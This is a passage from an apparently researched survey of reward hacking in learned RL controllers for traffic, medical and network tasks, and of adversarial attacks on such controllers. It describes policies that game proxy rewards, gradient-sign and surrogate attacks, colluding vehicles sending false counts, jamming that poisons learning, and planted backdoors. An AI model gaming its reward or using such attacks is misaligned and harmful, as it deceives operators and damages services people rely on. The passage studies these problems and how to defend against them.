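Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, but two of those cases, one in the pandemic task and one in the glucose task, depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The traffic failures are harder to dispute. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may provoke unrest. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin.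 At the prices in the study, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later reversed the roles in this task, making health the true reward and cost the proxy.

### Average speed at a highway merge

A hypothetical example shows how average speed can fail as a proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join it. If the car merges and all 21 drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the car stops on the ramp and never arrives, while the other 20 speed up to 30, the average is 20 × 30 ÷ 21, or about 28.6, so the proxy reward is 14% higher.

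Suppose also that each car has 5 kilometres to go. The 20 highway drivers save about 33 seconds each, or 11 minutes in total. Once the stopped car has waited more than 11 minutes, total commute time is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps growing. Sensors that covered only the highway would report an average speed of 30 and miss the stopped car, so the reward would have an error of scope as well as an error of concept.

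In the simulator, small networks let the car merge at the price of slowing the others slightly. Larger networks learned to stop it.

### Why better learners can do worse

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As networks grew, proxy reward tended to rise while true reward fell, and in four cases the fall was sudden. They call these sudden falls *phase transitions* because the controller switches to a different kind of behaviour once the network reaches a certain size. On the merge task, an engineer who tested only small networks would have found that the proxy worked.

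They also tested three other ways of making a learner more capable, each in a single task:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, true reward first rose with training and then fell. The same proxy had looked harmless when they varied network size.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Finer steps left proxy reward about the same but lowered true reward.
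- **Observation quality.** In the pandemic task, they increased the rate of random testing. Proxy reward barely changed, and true reward fell slightly.

A reward that has worked for years can therefore fail after an apparently harmless upgrade, such as a larger network or more frequent decisions. But the evidence for the last two effects is limited, since each comes from one task and the observation effect was small.

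Pan and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify bad policies before deployment. Each detector compared a policy with a trusted one that had moderate performance, and measured how differently the two would act in the same situations. It then classified the policy as acceptable or problematic. Random guessing scores 50% on the measure they used. The best result on the pandemic task was 88%, but the same detector scored only 57% on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. These scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies to classify.

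### Hidden costs in an autoscaler

Pan and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, whereas the Rossi autoscaler is a published allocator whose designers were trying to choose good weights. Its cost function gives a weight of 0.90 to compliance with the response-time limit, 0.09 to resource use and 0.01 to *reconfigurations*, which are changes to the number or size of containers. Khilji and colleagues found that, under normal conditions, the learned policy made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, while a simple threshold controller made 56. If each reconfiguration counts as one unit before weighting, 1,500 of them add only 15 units to the cost.

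When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30, the threshold controller's lead grew from 99 to 487 cost units. None of the weights they tried changed which controller had the lower cost in any test condition. This is weaker evidence than a case of reward hacking would be, because under normal conditions the threshold controller already had the lower cost with the original weights, so the learned policy was not exploiting the proxy to win. The original weights did hide a large difference in reconfigurations, which an operator might care about because starting and stopping containers takes time and can disrupt requests. Some of the learned policy's reconfigurations may also have come from exploration, because it keeps learning as it runs.

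Recent autoscalers still combine several aims in one reward. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, a 2026 benchmark, combines infrastructure cost and service-level compliance. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which presents an autoscaler for small servers near their users, also reports how much each weight affects the average reward. Varying the weight on service-level compliance changed the average reward by 0.449, compared with 0.230 for CPU efficiency, 0.120 for successful requests and 0.055 for stability. But a change in average reward does not show whether the controller behaved differently, so these figures cannot replace separate reports of violations and reconfigurations.

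The efficiency term in that reward may also have a loophole. The term is highest when CPU utilisation matches a target that the controller itself selects, so the controller could in principle raise this part of its reward by moving the target towards current utilisation, without using its machines any better. The larger weight on service-level compliance would limit the gain from doing this.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

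Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, an improvement in the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the missing room is worth no more than either of the others. In this example, the proxy can safely omit rooms only if they are together worth no more than any one room it includes.

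Even that safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 on the proxy and the second earns 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the set of policies includes every way of randomising, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

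The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. A small change to the policy's action probabilities changes these counts slightly, and the designer of the proxy cannot rule out any of the possible directions of change. Unless the two rewards rank all policies alike, some direction raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because small changes are still possible within that set. Deep controllers usually learn action probabilities, so they fall under this argument, at least when states and actions are finite in number.

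The result is a poor predictor of hacking because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find any of the conflicting policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, and four of the nine proxies in the earlier experiments did no harm as networks grew. They also proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies if at least two of those policies behave differently. This applies to an operator who chooses among a few fixed, tested configurations.

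### Why correlation is not enough

Engineers often justify a proxy reward by showing that it correlates with the true reward in existing data. Pan and colleagues tested this by running each policy 30 times and measuring the correlation between the two rewards. It was positive in most cases, including some with reward hacking. This may be partly because repeated runs of one policy differ mainly by chance. Light traffic, for example, improves both speed and commute time whatever the controller does. Such a correlation is weak evidence of how the two rewards will relate when the policy changes.

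Laidlaw and colleagues turned the engineers' reasoning into a definition. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and measure the correlation r between the two rewards over the states and actions it produces:

r = E[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ · (R − J(π₀, R))/σ ]

Here R̃ is the proxy, R is the true reward, π₀ is the base policy, J is the average reward, and σ̃ and σ are the two rewards' standard deviations under the base policy. R̃ is a *correlated proxy* if r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is a correlated proxy because human drivers who move faster usually arrive sooner. But drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the data contain little about the effects of doing so, and an optimiser is free to choose that behaviour.

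Their remedy is to penalise the controller for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. They proved that the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · [ G − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where G is the improvement in proxy reward in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the new policy goes somewhere the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

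Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual state. If a new policy spends 10% of its time there and divides the rest among the other states in the same proportions as before, χ² is about 0.82. The bound guarantees an improvement if proxy reward rises by more than 0.54 standard deviations. If the new policy spends 50% of its time in the unusual state, χ² is about 24, and proxy reward must rise by almost 3 standard deviations for the guarantee to apply.

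A simpler penalty, common in training language models, compares only the actions that two policies take in the same state. It can miss small changes whose effects build up. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps the actions similar but eventually moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in general.

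The experiments tested both penalties with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, and values closer to zero are better. Both penalties in the table use the χ² measure.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
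| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. Penalising unusual states and actions prevented this. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A controller that must stay close to existing practice cannot find a much better policy if that policy is very different.

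The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. In the traffic task, reducing it to a quarter of the best value gave a median reward of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose task, the strongest penalty on states and actions gave −113.3 thousand, worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength using the true reward, but an operator who had the true reward would not need a proxy.

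### Hedging against the proxy or repairing it

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address that last problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the controller against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy, and choose r by the resulting worst-case performance, without consulting the true reward. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. The earlier method uses a second neural network to estimate how unusual a situation is. They found that this network had received too little training, so the method let controllers visit situations the base policy never reached.

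In tests, the new method had the highest worst-case reward, and its true reward was competitive with the earlier method's. The first result is partly due to the method's design, since it optimises worst-case reward. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and the distance between cars. Designers can use it to find which weights would do the most damage if they were wrong, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included quantities missing from training.

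Another approach is to use people's feedback to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the engineer's proxy and learns a correction to it from people's choices between pairs of runs. At the merge, a person would compare a run in which the ramp car stays stopped with a reference policy's run, in which the car joins the highway. If they prefer the second, the method lowers the reward for what happened in the first, retrains the controller and asks for new comparisons. Where the proxy already agrees with people's choices, the method changes it as little as possible.

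This method matched or beat all the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, and it worked even when the reference policy was random. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error. Human judges may not notice one stranded car in a long recording of smooth traffic. The repair was also incomplete in the glucose task, where training longer on the corrected reward eventually made performance worse.

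*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, when a designer has only a verbal description of the goal. It reuses the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, with two alternative true rewards for each, and distinguishes descriptions that a stakeholder could realistically give from more detailed ones. Reusing these tasks makes methods easier to compare, but none of them involves servers, spectrum or network bandwidth.

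### Weighted sums and hard constraints

In a weighted sum, good performance on one term can make up for bad performance on another. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps them apart:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every i

Each cᵢ measures something the operator wants to limit, such as the share of periods in which a service misses its latency limit, and dᵢ is the most the operator will accept. One common training method subtracts λᵢ(J(π, cᵢ) − dᵢ) from the reward for each constraint. It raises the multiplier λᵢ while the controller breaks the constraint and lowers it when J(π, cᵢ) is below dᵢ. The controller still trains on a weighted sum, but the training method adjusts the weights to meet the operator's stated limits.

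A constrained formulation lets operators state the limit directly, whereas with a weighted sum they have to work out what the weights imply. If the Rossi autoscaler's resource term is the share of ten possible replicas in use, an extra replica adds a penalty of 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 per step, and a missed response-time limit adds 0.90. Leaving later effects aside, the controller should add the replica only if this lowers the probability of a violation by more than one percentage point. With weights of 0.80 and 0.19, the threshold would be about 2.4 points. Few operators would recognise either rule as their agreement with customers. Khilji and colleagues argue that objectives should come from such agreements and recommend constrained formulations for this reason, although they did not test a constrained controller.

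Many designs instead turn the constraint into a penalty, which discourages violations but does not rule them out. *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (2026) describes a controller that divides radio spectrum among services for connected vehicles. The controller's reward follows one formula when all the vehicle services meet their delay limits and another when any service misses its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based RAN Slicing with Efficient Inter-Slice Isolation* (2025) gives a negative reward when the controller allocates more bandwidth than exists or breaks certain other rules.

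Some rules need no penalty. For example, a controller cannot remove a replica when there are none, and traffic shares must sum to one. Khilji and colleagues point out that engineers know such rules before training starts, because the system's interfaces define them. Software can enforce these rules by removing impossible actions from the controller's choices or rescaling its output so that the shares sum to one. The controller still has to learn how to meet a latency limit, because that depends on future demand.

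Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints replace the problem of choosing the right reward with that of choosing the right constraints. At the merge, requiring an average speed of at least 25 metres per second would still allow the stopped car. A limit on each car's waiting time would prevent it, but the designer would have to foresee the problem to add that limit. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies to policies that satisfy a constraint with some margin, so a controller can still hack the reward while staying within the limits.

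Constraints on averages also permit concentrated failures. A service that may miss its limit 1% of the time could meet that target over a week and still be unusable for an hour and 40 minutes straight. When demand exceeds what all the available machines can serve, no policy satisfies the constraint, so the controller cannot use the constraint alone to choose between policies. It can still use a weighted sum if the penalty grows with the size of the overload. The Rossi-style penalty does not grow this way, because it is the same whether a response misses the time limit by a millisecond or a minute.

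## Attacks on controllers in simulation

A controller with a well-chosen reward still allocates badly if someone falsifies its inputs. Researchers have attacked learned controllers for power grids, radio networks and traffic lights, almost always in simulation, and many report large losses. To interpret such a loss, an operator needs to know whether a non-learning controller would have suffered it too, and whether a real attacker could get the access that the experiment assumes. The operator also needs to know what the researchers measured, since an attack can change many decisions without doing much harm to the service as a whole.

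### How a small change in the input alters the action

To train a neural network, software computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and strength of each parameter's effect on the network's error. The same calculation works for the inputs. An attacker can use it to find out which way to move each measurement so that the controller becomes less likely to take its normal action. The *fast gradient sign method* does this in one step:

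x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the true input, θ the network's parameters, y the action the controller would normally take, and L a loss that grows as that action becomes less likely. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every value in x changes by the same amount, ε. Stronger attacks repeat the step several times and trim the result whenever it is more than ε from the true input.

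Suppose a controller chooses between two actions by comparing their scores, and each of its 100 inputs shifts the difference between the scores by 0.1 per unit. An attacker who moves every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the difference by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.05. If the normal action scores 0.3 higher, the attack reverses the decision, but random noise almost never does. For small changes, a real network behaves roughly like this weighted sum. Wu and colleagues note that this sensitivity is most pronounced in networks with many inputs, which controllers of large systems usually have.

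A *white-box* attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A *black-box* attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to feed the controller trial inputs, or at least watch it work. The attacker can then use the observed inputs and outputs to train a *surrogate*, a network that imitates the controller, and compute the attack on the surrogate instead. These false inputs often work on the real controller too.

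### False measurements on a power grid

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) attacked controllers for two power grid tasks. In topology control, the controller switches lines and reconfigures substations so that no line overloads as demand changes. In voltage regulation, it sets the output of generators and batteries. The attacker could alter the controller's measurements by up to 5%, which Chen and colleagues assumed was small enough to pass the grid's checks for faulty data.

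Their attacker does not have the network's parameters, but can submit trial inputs and see how the controller responds. It estimates the gradient by nudging one measurement at a time:

ĝᵢ ≈ [L(s + h eᵢ) − L(s − h eᵢ)] / 2h

where s is the list of measurements, eᵢ picks out measurement i, and h is a small step. A rough estimate is enough because the attack uses only its sign.

On topology control, the attack reduced average reward over 200 test runs from 202 to 42, a loss of 79%. Random noise within the same limit reduced it to 169, a loss of 17%. The attack also made the grid fail sooner, after 5 steps on average instead of 18, so it damaged the overall outcome and not just single decisions. But the controller was poor even without an attack, since winning controllers from competitions on the same type of task have lasted more than 700 steps.

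Chen and colleagues found that the controller's estimates for its best few actions were very close together, so its choice among them was easy to change. Such a change should reduce the reward only slightly if the estimates are accurate. The large loss of reward suggests that the estimates were inaccurate, or that small losses built up over successive steps.

Only the voltage task included a non-learning controller under the same attack, a model predictive controller that plans its actions using an approximate physical model of the grid. On a standard 39-node test network, its average reward fell from −1.41 to −2.44, while those of two learned controllers fell from −2.91 to −15.44 and from −1.42 to −8.21. On a smaller network, the model predictive controller's reward hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that the learned controllers were more fragile, although rewards varied a lot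 between runs, and one learned controller even scored better with random noise than without it.

The attacker could also aim for a particular kind of damage. In one simulated day, false measurements led a learned controller to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours.

These results assume an attacker with extensive access, who can alter measurements from across the grid and query the controller twice per measurement at every step of the search. Chen and colleagues consider query access realistic. However, a grid operator has no reason to answer trial queries from strangers, so the attacker would probably need a stolen copy of the controller or a good surrogate.

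### Training a controller under attack

*Adversarial training* exposes a controller to attacks while it learns. In its full form it solves

max_θ min_θ′ J(θ, θ′)

where J is the controller's expected reward, θ its parameters, and θ′ the parameters of an adversary that is learning to reduce that reward. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tried a simpler version on topology control. They first trained an adversary against an existing controller, then kept the adversary fixed while the controller trained further.

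Their adversary disconnects power lines at most once every 50 steps, where each step represents five minutes. It chooses from about a sixth of the lines, and the controller still receives accurate measurements of the damaged grid. The controller they trained had won a grid-control competition in 2020. The table shows the average number of steps it lasted before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864.

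| Attack used in training | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring busy lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

After training against the learned adversary, the controller lasted about 28 hours under that adversary's attacks instead of 4, and it avoided blackouts when nobody attacked. Training against random cuts gave no protection from the learned adversary, so hardening a controller with random disturbances may add little security against a deliberate attack. The adversary in the 28-hour result did not retrain, and an attacker who studied the improved controller might do better.

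The experiments also cast doubt on keeping a controller secret as a defence. An adversary trained only on the winning controller cut the survival of the competition's third-placed controller from 451 steps to 98. The same adversary cut the winner's survival from 790 steps to 18, but the comparison is unfair to the winner because the adversary was trained on it. With an adversary trained on a different, weaker controller, the winner lost more reward than the third-placed controller but survived slightly longer. Pan and colleagues did not run a non-learning controller under any of these attacks, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from losing the lines and how much from the learned controllers' response.

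Training that works against line cuts may not work against observation attacks. After a cut, the controller's readings show the damage, so it can learn to route power around the gap. When false readings make two grid states look identical, the controller can at best learn to choose actions that are tolerable in both. Wu and colleagues also cite research on neural networks generally, which found that adversarial training takes a great deal of computing power and that more sophisticated attacks may still defeat a defended network.

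### Radio networks

An open radio access network lets operators combine equipment and control software from different suppliers. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) attacked a controller for such a network. The controller divides blocks of spectrum among 40 users of four base stations. The users belong to three *slices*, virtual networks with separate service targets: broadband for video, machine-type for sensors, and low-latency for uses such as communication between vehicles. The attacker knows the network's parameters and uses compromised or fake phones to make small changes to its channel measurements.

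The one-step gradient sign attack reduced the share of successful allocation attempts only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.0%. A repeated version, which Ergu and colleagues call policy infiltration, reduced it to 22.3%, a fall of 60 percentage points, or 73% of the original rate. They report a decline of 77.74%, but that figure is 100 minus the final success rate of 22.26%.

Users' data rates fell by less than the number of successful allocations, which dropped by 82%. The broadband rate fell by 30%, from 3.39 to 2.36 megabits per second, and the low-latency rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03. Ergu and colleagues report the low-latency drop as a 40% loss, but the figures are so heavily rounded that the true loss could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%.

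The experiments did not include an attack on a conventional scheduler. Round-robin scheduling gives each user a turn without using channel measurements, so false measurements would not have affected it, although it wastes capacity when channels differ. The access assumed for the attacker is only partly realistic. Fake phones are feasible, and one control interface in the open standard lacks encryption, but outsiders would not normally have the controller's parameters.

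*FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reduces what the attacker needs to know. The target is a learned scheduler for a base station whose antennas can serve several users on the same frequency at once. Users with similar channels interfere with one another, so every millisecond the scheduler picks up to four of the eight users to balance speed against fairness. The attackers are ordinary users who misreport their own channels. They have a copy of the scheduler's policy but cannot see the other users' channels.

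The attackers can work out the likely range of the victims' channels from their copy of the scheduler, which contains the mean and spread of every input from training because the scheduler uses them to rescale its measurements. They then use a method from formal verification that computes limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. This gives an upper limit on the score of any choice that includes a victim, and the attackers search for false reports that lower this limit. They need to search only once and can keep sending the same reports.

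When four of eight users attacked, the worst-served victim's data rate fell from 88.5 to 26.6 megabytes per second, a loss of 70%. An attack that tested sampled values of the victims' channels, instead of covering the whole range, reduced the rate only to 52.3. When eight of sixteen users attacked, the loss was 46%. A single attacker among sixteen users cut victims' rates by 9.5% more than a user sending random reports did.

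Attackers without a copy of the policy could still do damage by sending random reports. When half the users did this, the scheduler did no better than picking users at random. Aggregate measures can hide the harm. In the sixteen-user test, the scheduler's overall proportional fairness score hardly changed, while the worst-served victim lost almost half its data rate.

Le and colleagues ran four conventional schedulers, but only without an attack. Most of those schedulers also depend on channel measurements, so false reports would presumably affect them. The claim that one set of reports keeps working as victims move needs a longer test, because each simulation covered 500 one-millisecond slots, in which a user moving at the stated average speed travels 1.4 metres.

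*Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a satellite controller to point up to eight radio beams at areas on the ground and divide power among them. A white-box attacker changed the satellite's estimates of link strength by up to 10%, using the gradient sign method and two stronger, iterative versions of it. The attacks changed the network's internal scores, but at every power level tested, the reward was nearly the same as without an attack.

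Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why the attack had little effect. The controller also uses inputs the attacker did not alter, such as queue lengths and user positions. It picks the highest-ranked beams, so a small change in the scores matters only if it changes which beams are at the top. The attack was also weak, because a 10% change in link strength is less than one decibel. The result is therefore good evidence that this controller tolerates small errors in one type of input, but not that it would resist an attacker who could falsify queue lengths. Zheng and colleagues did not attack the conventional methods they used for comparison. One of these visits every area in a fixed sequence, so false link estimates could not have changed its choice of beams.

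### False reports at traffic lights

The attackers in the grid and satellite studies tamper with measurements inside the operator's system, but a road user may only need to send false messages. Some planned traffic signals count vehicles using radio messages that the vehicles send. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) tested what happens if some drivers exaggerate the number of vehicles present. They simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, with 30 signals run by learned controllers. Thirty vehicles, chosen at random, colluded to shorten their own journeys. Each could claim to be up to ten vehicles, as a car carrying several digital certificates might.

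The colluders could see traffic near the next junction but knew nothing about the signals' policy. They used reinforcement learning to decide when to exaggerate and by how much. Their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while that of other vehicles rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. In total, the colluders saved about 425 seconds and everyone else lost about 7,200, or about 17 seconds for each second the colluders saved. The wait of other vehicles varied widely between runs, so this ratio is only approximate.

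Colluders could get most of the gain without learning. Those who always claimed to be ten vehicles waited 2.0 seconds and so got 94% of the full improvement. This undermines Qu and colleagues' proposal to update the signals' policy often enough that colluders cannot learn to exploit it. They estimate that a third of the colluders' training would take at least a year on real roads, but a driver who always claims to be ten vehicles does not need to train. Stricter control of certificates, which they also recommend, would address both attacks.

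When Qu and colleagues increased the colluding group from 5 vehicles to 30, the total time saved rose but the saving per vehicle fell, because colluders more often met at junctions where they wanted different lights to turn green. Existing members therefore have a reason to keep the group small.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) considers a single attacker at a simulated junction modelled on a real one in Cologne. The controller is frozen and reads the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker sees only the signals and the two lanes of its own approach. It can add phantom vehicles to the reported queues in those two lanes but cannot remove real ones. It uses what it sees to train a surrogate that predicts the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with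 99% for a surrogate that sees every lane.

The table gives the average waiting time when the attacker may add up to ten phantom vehicles per lane. The two white-box results come from a separate set of runs with almost the same starting point.

| Attacker | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 |
| Random number of phantom vehicles | 9.8 |
| Surrogate trained on own approach | 15.4 |
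| Surrogate trained on all approaches | 16.7 |
| White-box, adding vehicles on own approach only | 17.0 |
| Always the maximum number of phantom vehicles | 17.5 |
| White-box, free to change any input up or down | 56.4 |

Knowing more about the controller barely helped an attacker that could only lengthen its own queue, because always reporting the maximum queue length worked at least as well as any calculated attack. Being able to change every input helped much more. Many white-box studies assume the attacker can do this, so their risk estimates could be several times too high when the attacker is a road user. A method that attacks only at critical moments had no effect here, because it identified such moments in only about 4% of decisions.

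The controller responded to the phantom vehicles by giving the attacker's approach more green time, 66% instead of 46%. Vehicles on that approach waited 1.7 seconds instead of 2.2, while those on the other three waited 14.8 instead of 3.2. The attacker therefore saves very little time, unlike the colluders in Monaco, and would need some other motive. Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five separately trained controllers. All of them got worse, and the average wait rose from 5.4 seconds to 11.9. The controller in the table was thus more vulnerable than most.

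They also ran a fixed-time plan, which changes the lights on a set schedule. Its average wait was 38.9 seconds, and false reports cannot change this because the plan does not use reports. With twenty phantom vehicles per lane, the most damaging of the realistic attacks raised the learned controller's wait to 28.4 seconds. An operator choosing between the two would prefer the learned controller even under constant attack.

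However, fixed timing is a weak baseline. A simple rule that responds to traffic, such as giving green to the longest queue, would be a better comparison. That rule would also be vulnerable. If the true queues are 3 and 12 vehicles, adding ten phantom vehicles to the shorter one would reverse its decision. Saleh and colleagues also list an earlier false-report attack on I-SIG, a signal controller for connected vehicles that does not use reinforcement learning. They conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel, so any controller that trusts the reports would share it.

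### What the attacker must control

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Non-learning controller under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Grid measurements | True measurements and responses to trial inputs | Yes, for voltage only |
| Ergu and colleagues | Channel measurements | The full network | No |
| Le and colleagues | Attackers' own channel reports | The full network, but not victims' channels | No |
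| Zheng and colleagues | Estimates of link strength | The full network | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Vehicle counts claimed by 30 cars | Nothing, if they always claim ten | No |
| Saleh and colleagues | Vehicle counts on one approach | Nothing, if it always reports the maximum | Fixed-time plan, which ignores reports |

The two traffic attacks need the least knowledge, but they depend on weak identity checks. A "single" attacker at the Cologne junction must either control the device that reports for a whole approach or send messages under many false identities. The number of identities needed depends on how the reporting system works, and Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated car could be counted as twenty cars.

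The last column shows the main gap in this research. Of the six studies, only the voltage experiment shows a learned controller losing more than a conventional one that relied on the same false data. Khilji and colleagues made more comparisons of this kind when they tested DeepRM, Decima and the Rossi autoscaler.

### Attacks on the learning signal

A controller that keeps learning after deployment can also learn bad behavior from an attack. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies a controller that decides which slices of a radio network to serve in each time slot. The attacker is a jammer that transmits interference to make selected transmissions fail. It uses its own reinforcement learning to choose targets, based only on the radio activity it overhears, including the short signals that phones send when a transmission fails. It does not tamper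 with the controller's inputs, and it needs less access to the operator's systems than any other attacker described here.

The controller's reward is

r = Σ wₖ sₖ − 2 Σ (1 − SLAₖ)

where wₖ is the priority of slice k, sₖ is 1 if the controller serves a request from that slice successfully, and SLAₖ is 1 if the slice has met its service targets over the last 20 slots. A jammed transmission lowers both parts of the reward, so the controller may learn that serving the slice is not worthwhile. This makes the attack a form of poisoning, even though the failures are real.

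The jammer can block five units of spectrum at a time. Broadband needs all five, whereas the low-latency slice needs three and the machine-type slice one, so the jammer can block those two together. It learned to do so, and both suffered severe violations of their service targets while broadband was nearly unaffected. This result depends on the traffic settings. Broadband has a request in 60% of slots, and the other two in 40% and 30%, so jamming the pair causes about 0.7 failures per slot and jamming broadband causes 0.6. With slightly more broadband traffic, the jammer would have done better to target broadband.

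When the jamming stopped, broadband recovered quickly and the other two slices took longer. The controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked. Part of the delay comes from how the targets work. The low-latency slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots and must have 95% of them served, so a single failure usually breaks the target until that failure drops out of the 20-slot window. That failure can lead to penalties of up to 40 units of reward, a hundred times the value of serving the request. The controller's inputs also leave out the recent service record, so they don't show why it is penalized in slots where it made no mistake.

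Tashman and Cherkaoui did not separate the harm done by the jamming itself from the harm done by what the controller learned. They could have done so by testing, under the same jamming, a fixed rule that serves every request. The rule would never have to choose between slices, because the three together need nine units of spectrum and the base station has eleven. It would also keep serving requests during jamming, because it does not learn. The experiment shows that a jammer can disrupt service and that a learning controller recovers afterwards, but it is weak evidence that the learning made the disruption worse.

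Other attacks on learning require access to the training process. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite a 2025 study by Lacava and colleagues of controllers for open radio networks, which found that attackers could manipulate the controllers' decisions and severely degrade the network by poisoning the training data. The study also covered *backdoors*, which an attacker plants by altering the training data so that the controller behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its inputs, and then takes a harmful action. Freezing the controller's parameters before deployment prevents the jammer from altering them but does not remove a backdoor they already contain. Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger pattern.

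## Automatic search for failures and formal verification

Engineers usually test a controller on recorded traces or handwritten scenarios, which reveal only the failures those conditions trigger. A program can instead search for conditions that make a particular controller perform badly. A solver can also check whether a requirement holds for every input in a range, returning either a proof or an input that violates it. Researchers have applied both methods mainly to network controllers.

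### Searching for avoidable failures

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that looks for network conditions in which a controller does badly although good performance is possible. If the adversary could choose any conditions, it could cut the link, which would reveal nothing about the controller. They applied the adversary to video streaming and congestion control.

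*Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) describes the video version. For each chunk, the adversary observes the player's last bitrate, its buffer, the possible sizes of the next chunk, the number of chunks left, and the speed and duration of the last download. It then sets the next bandwidth and receives a reward of roughly

(best possible score − controller's score) − |change in bandwidth|

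The last term discourages wild swings.

Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, extended the method to real protocol code. They score a trace by

(reference − target) ÷ max(reference, target)

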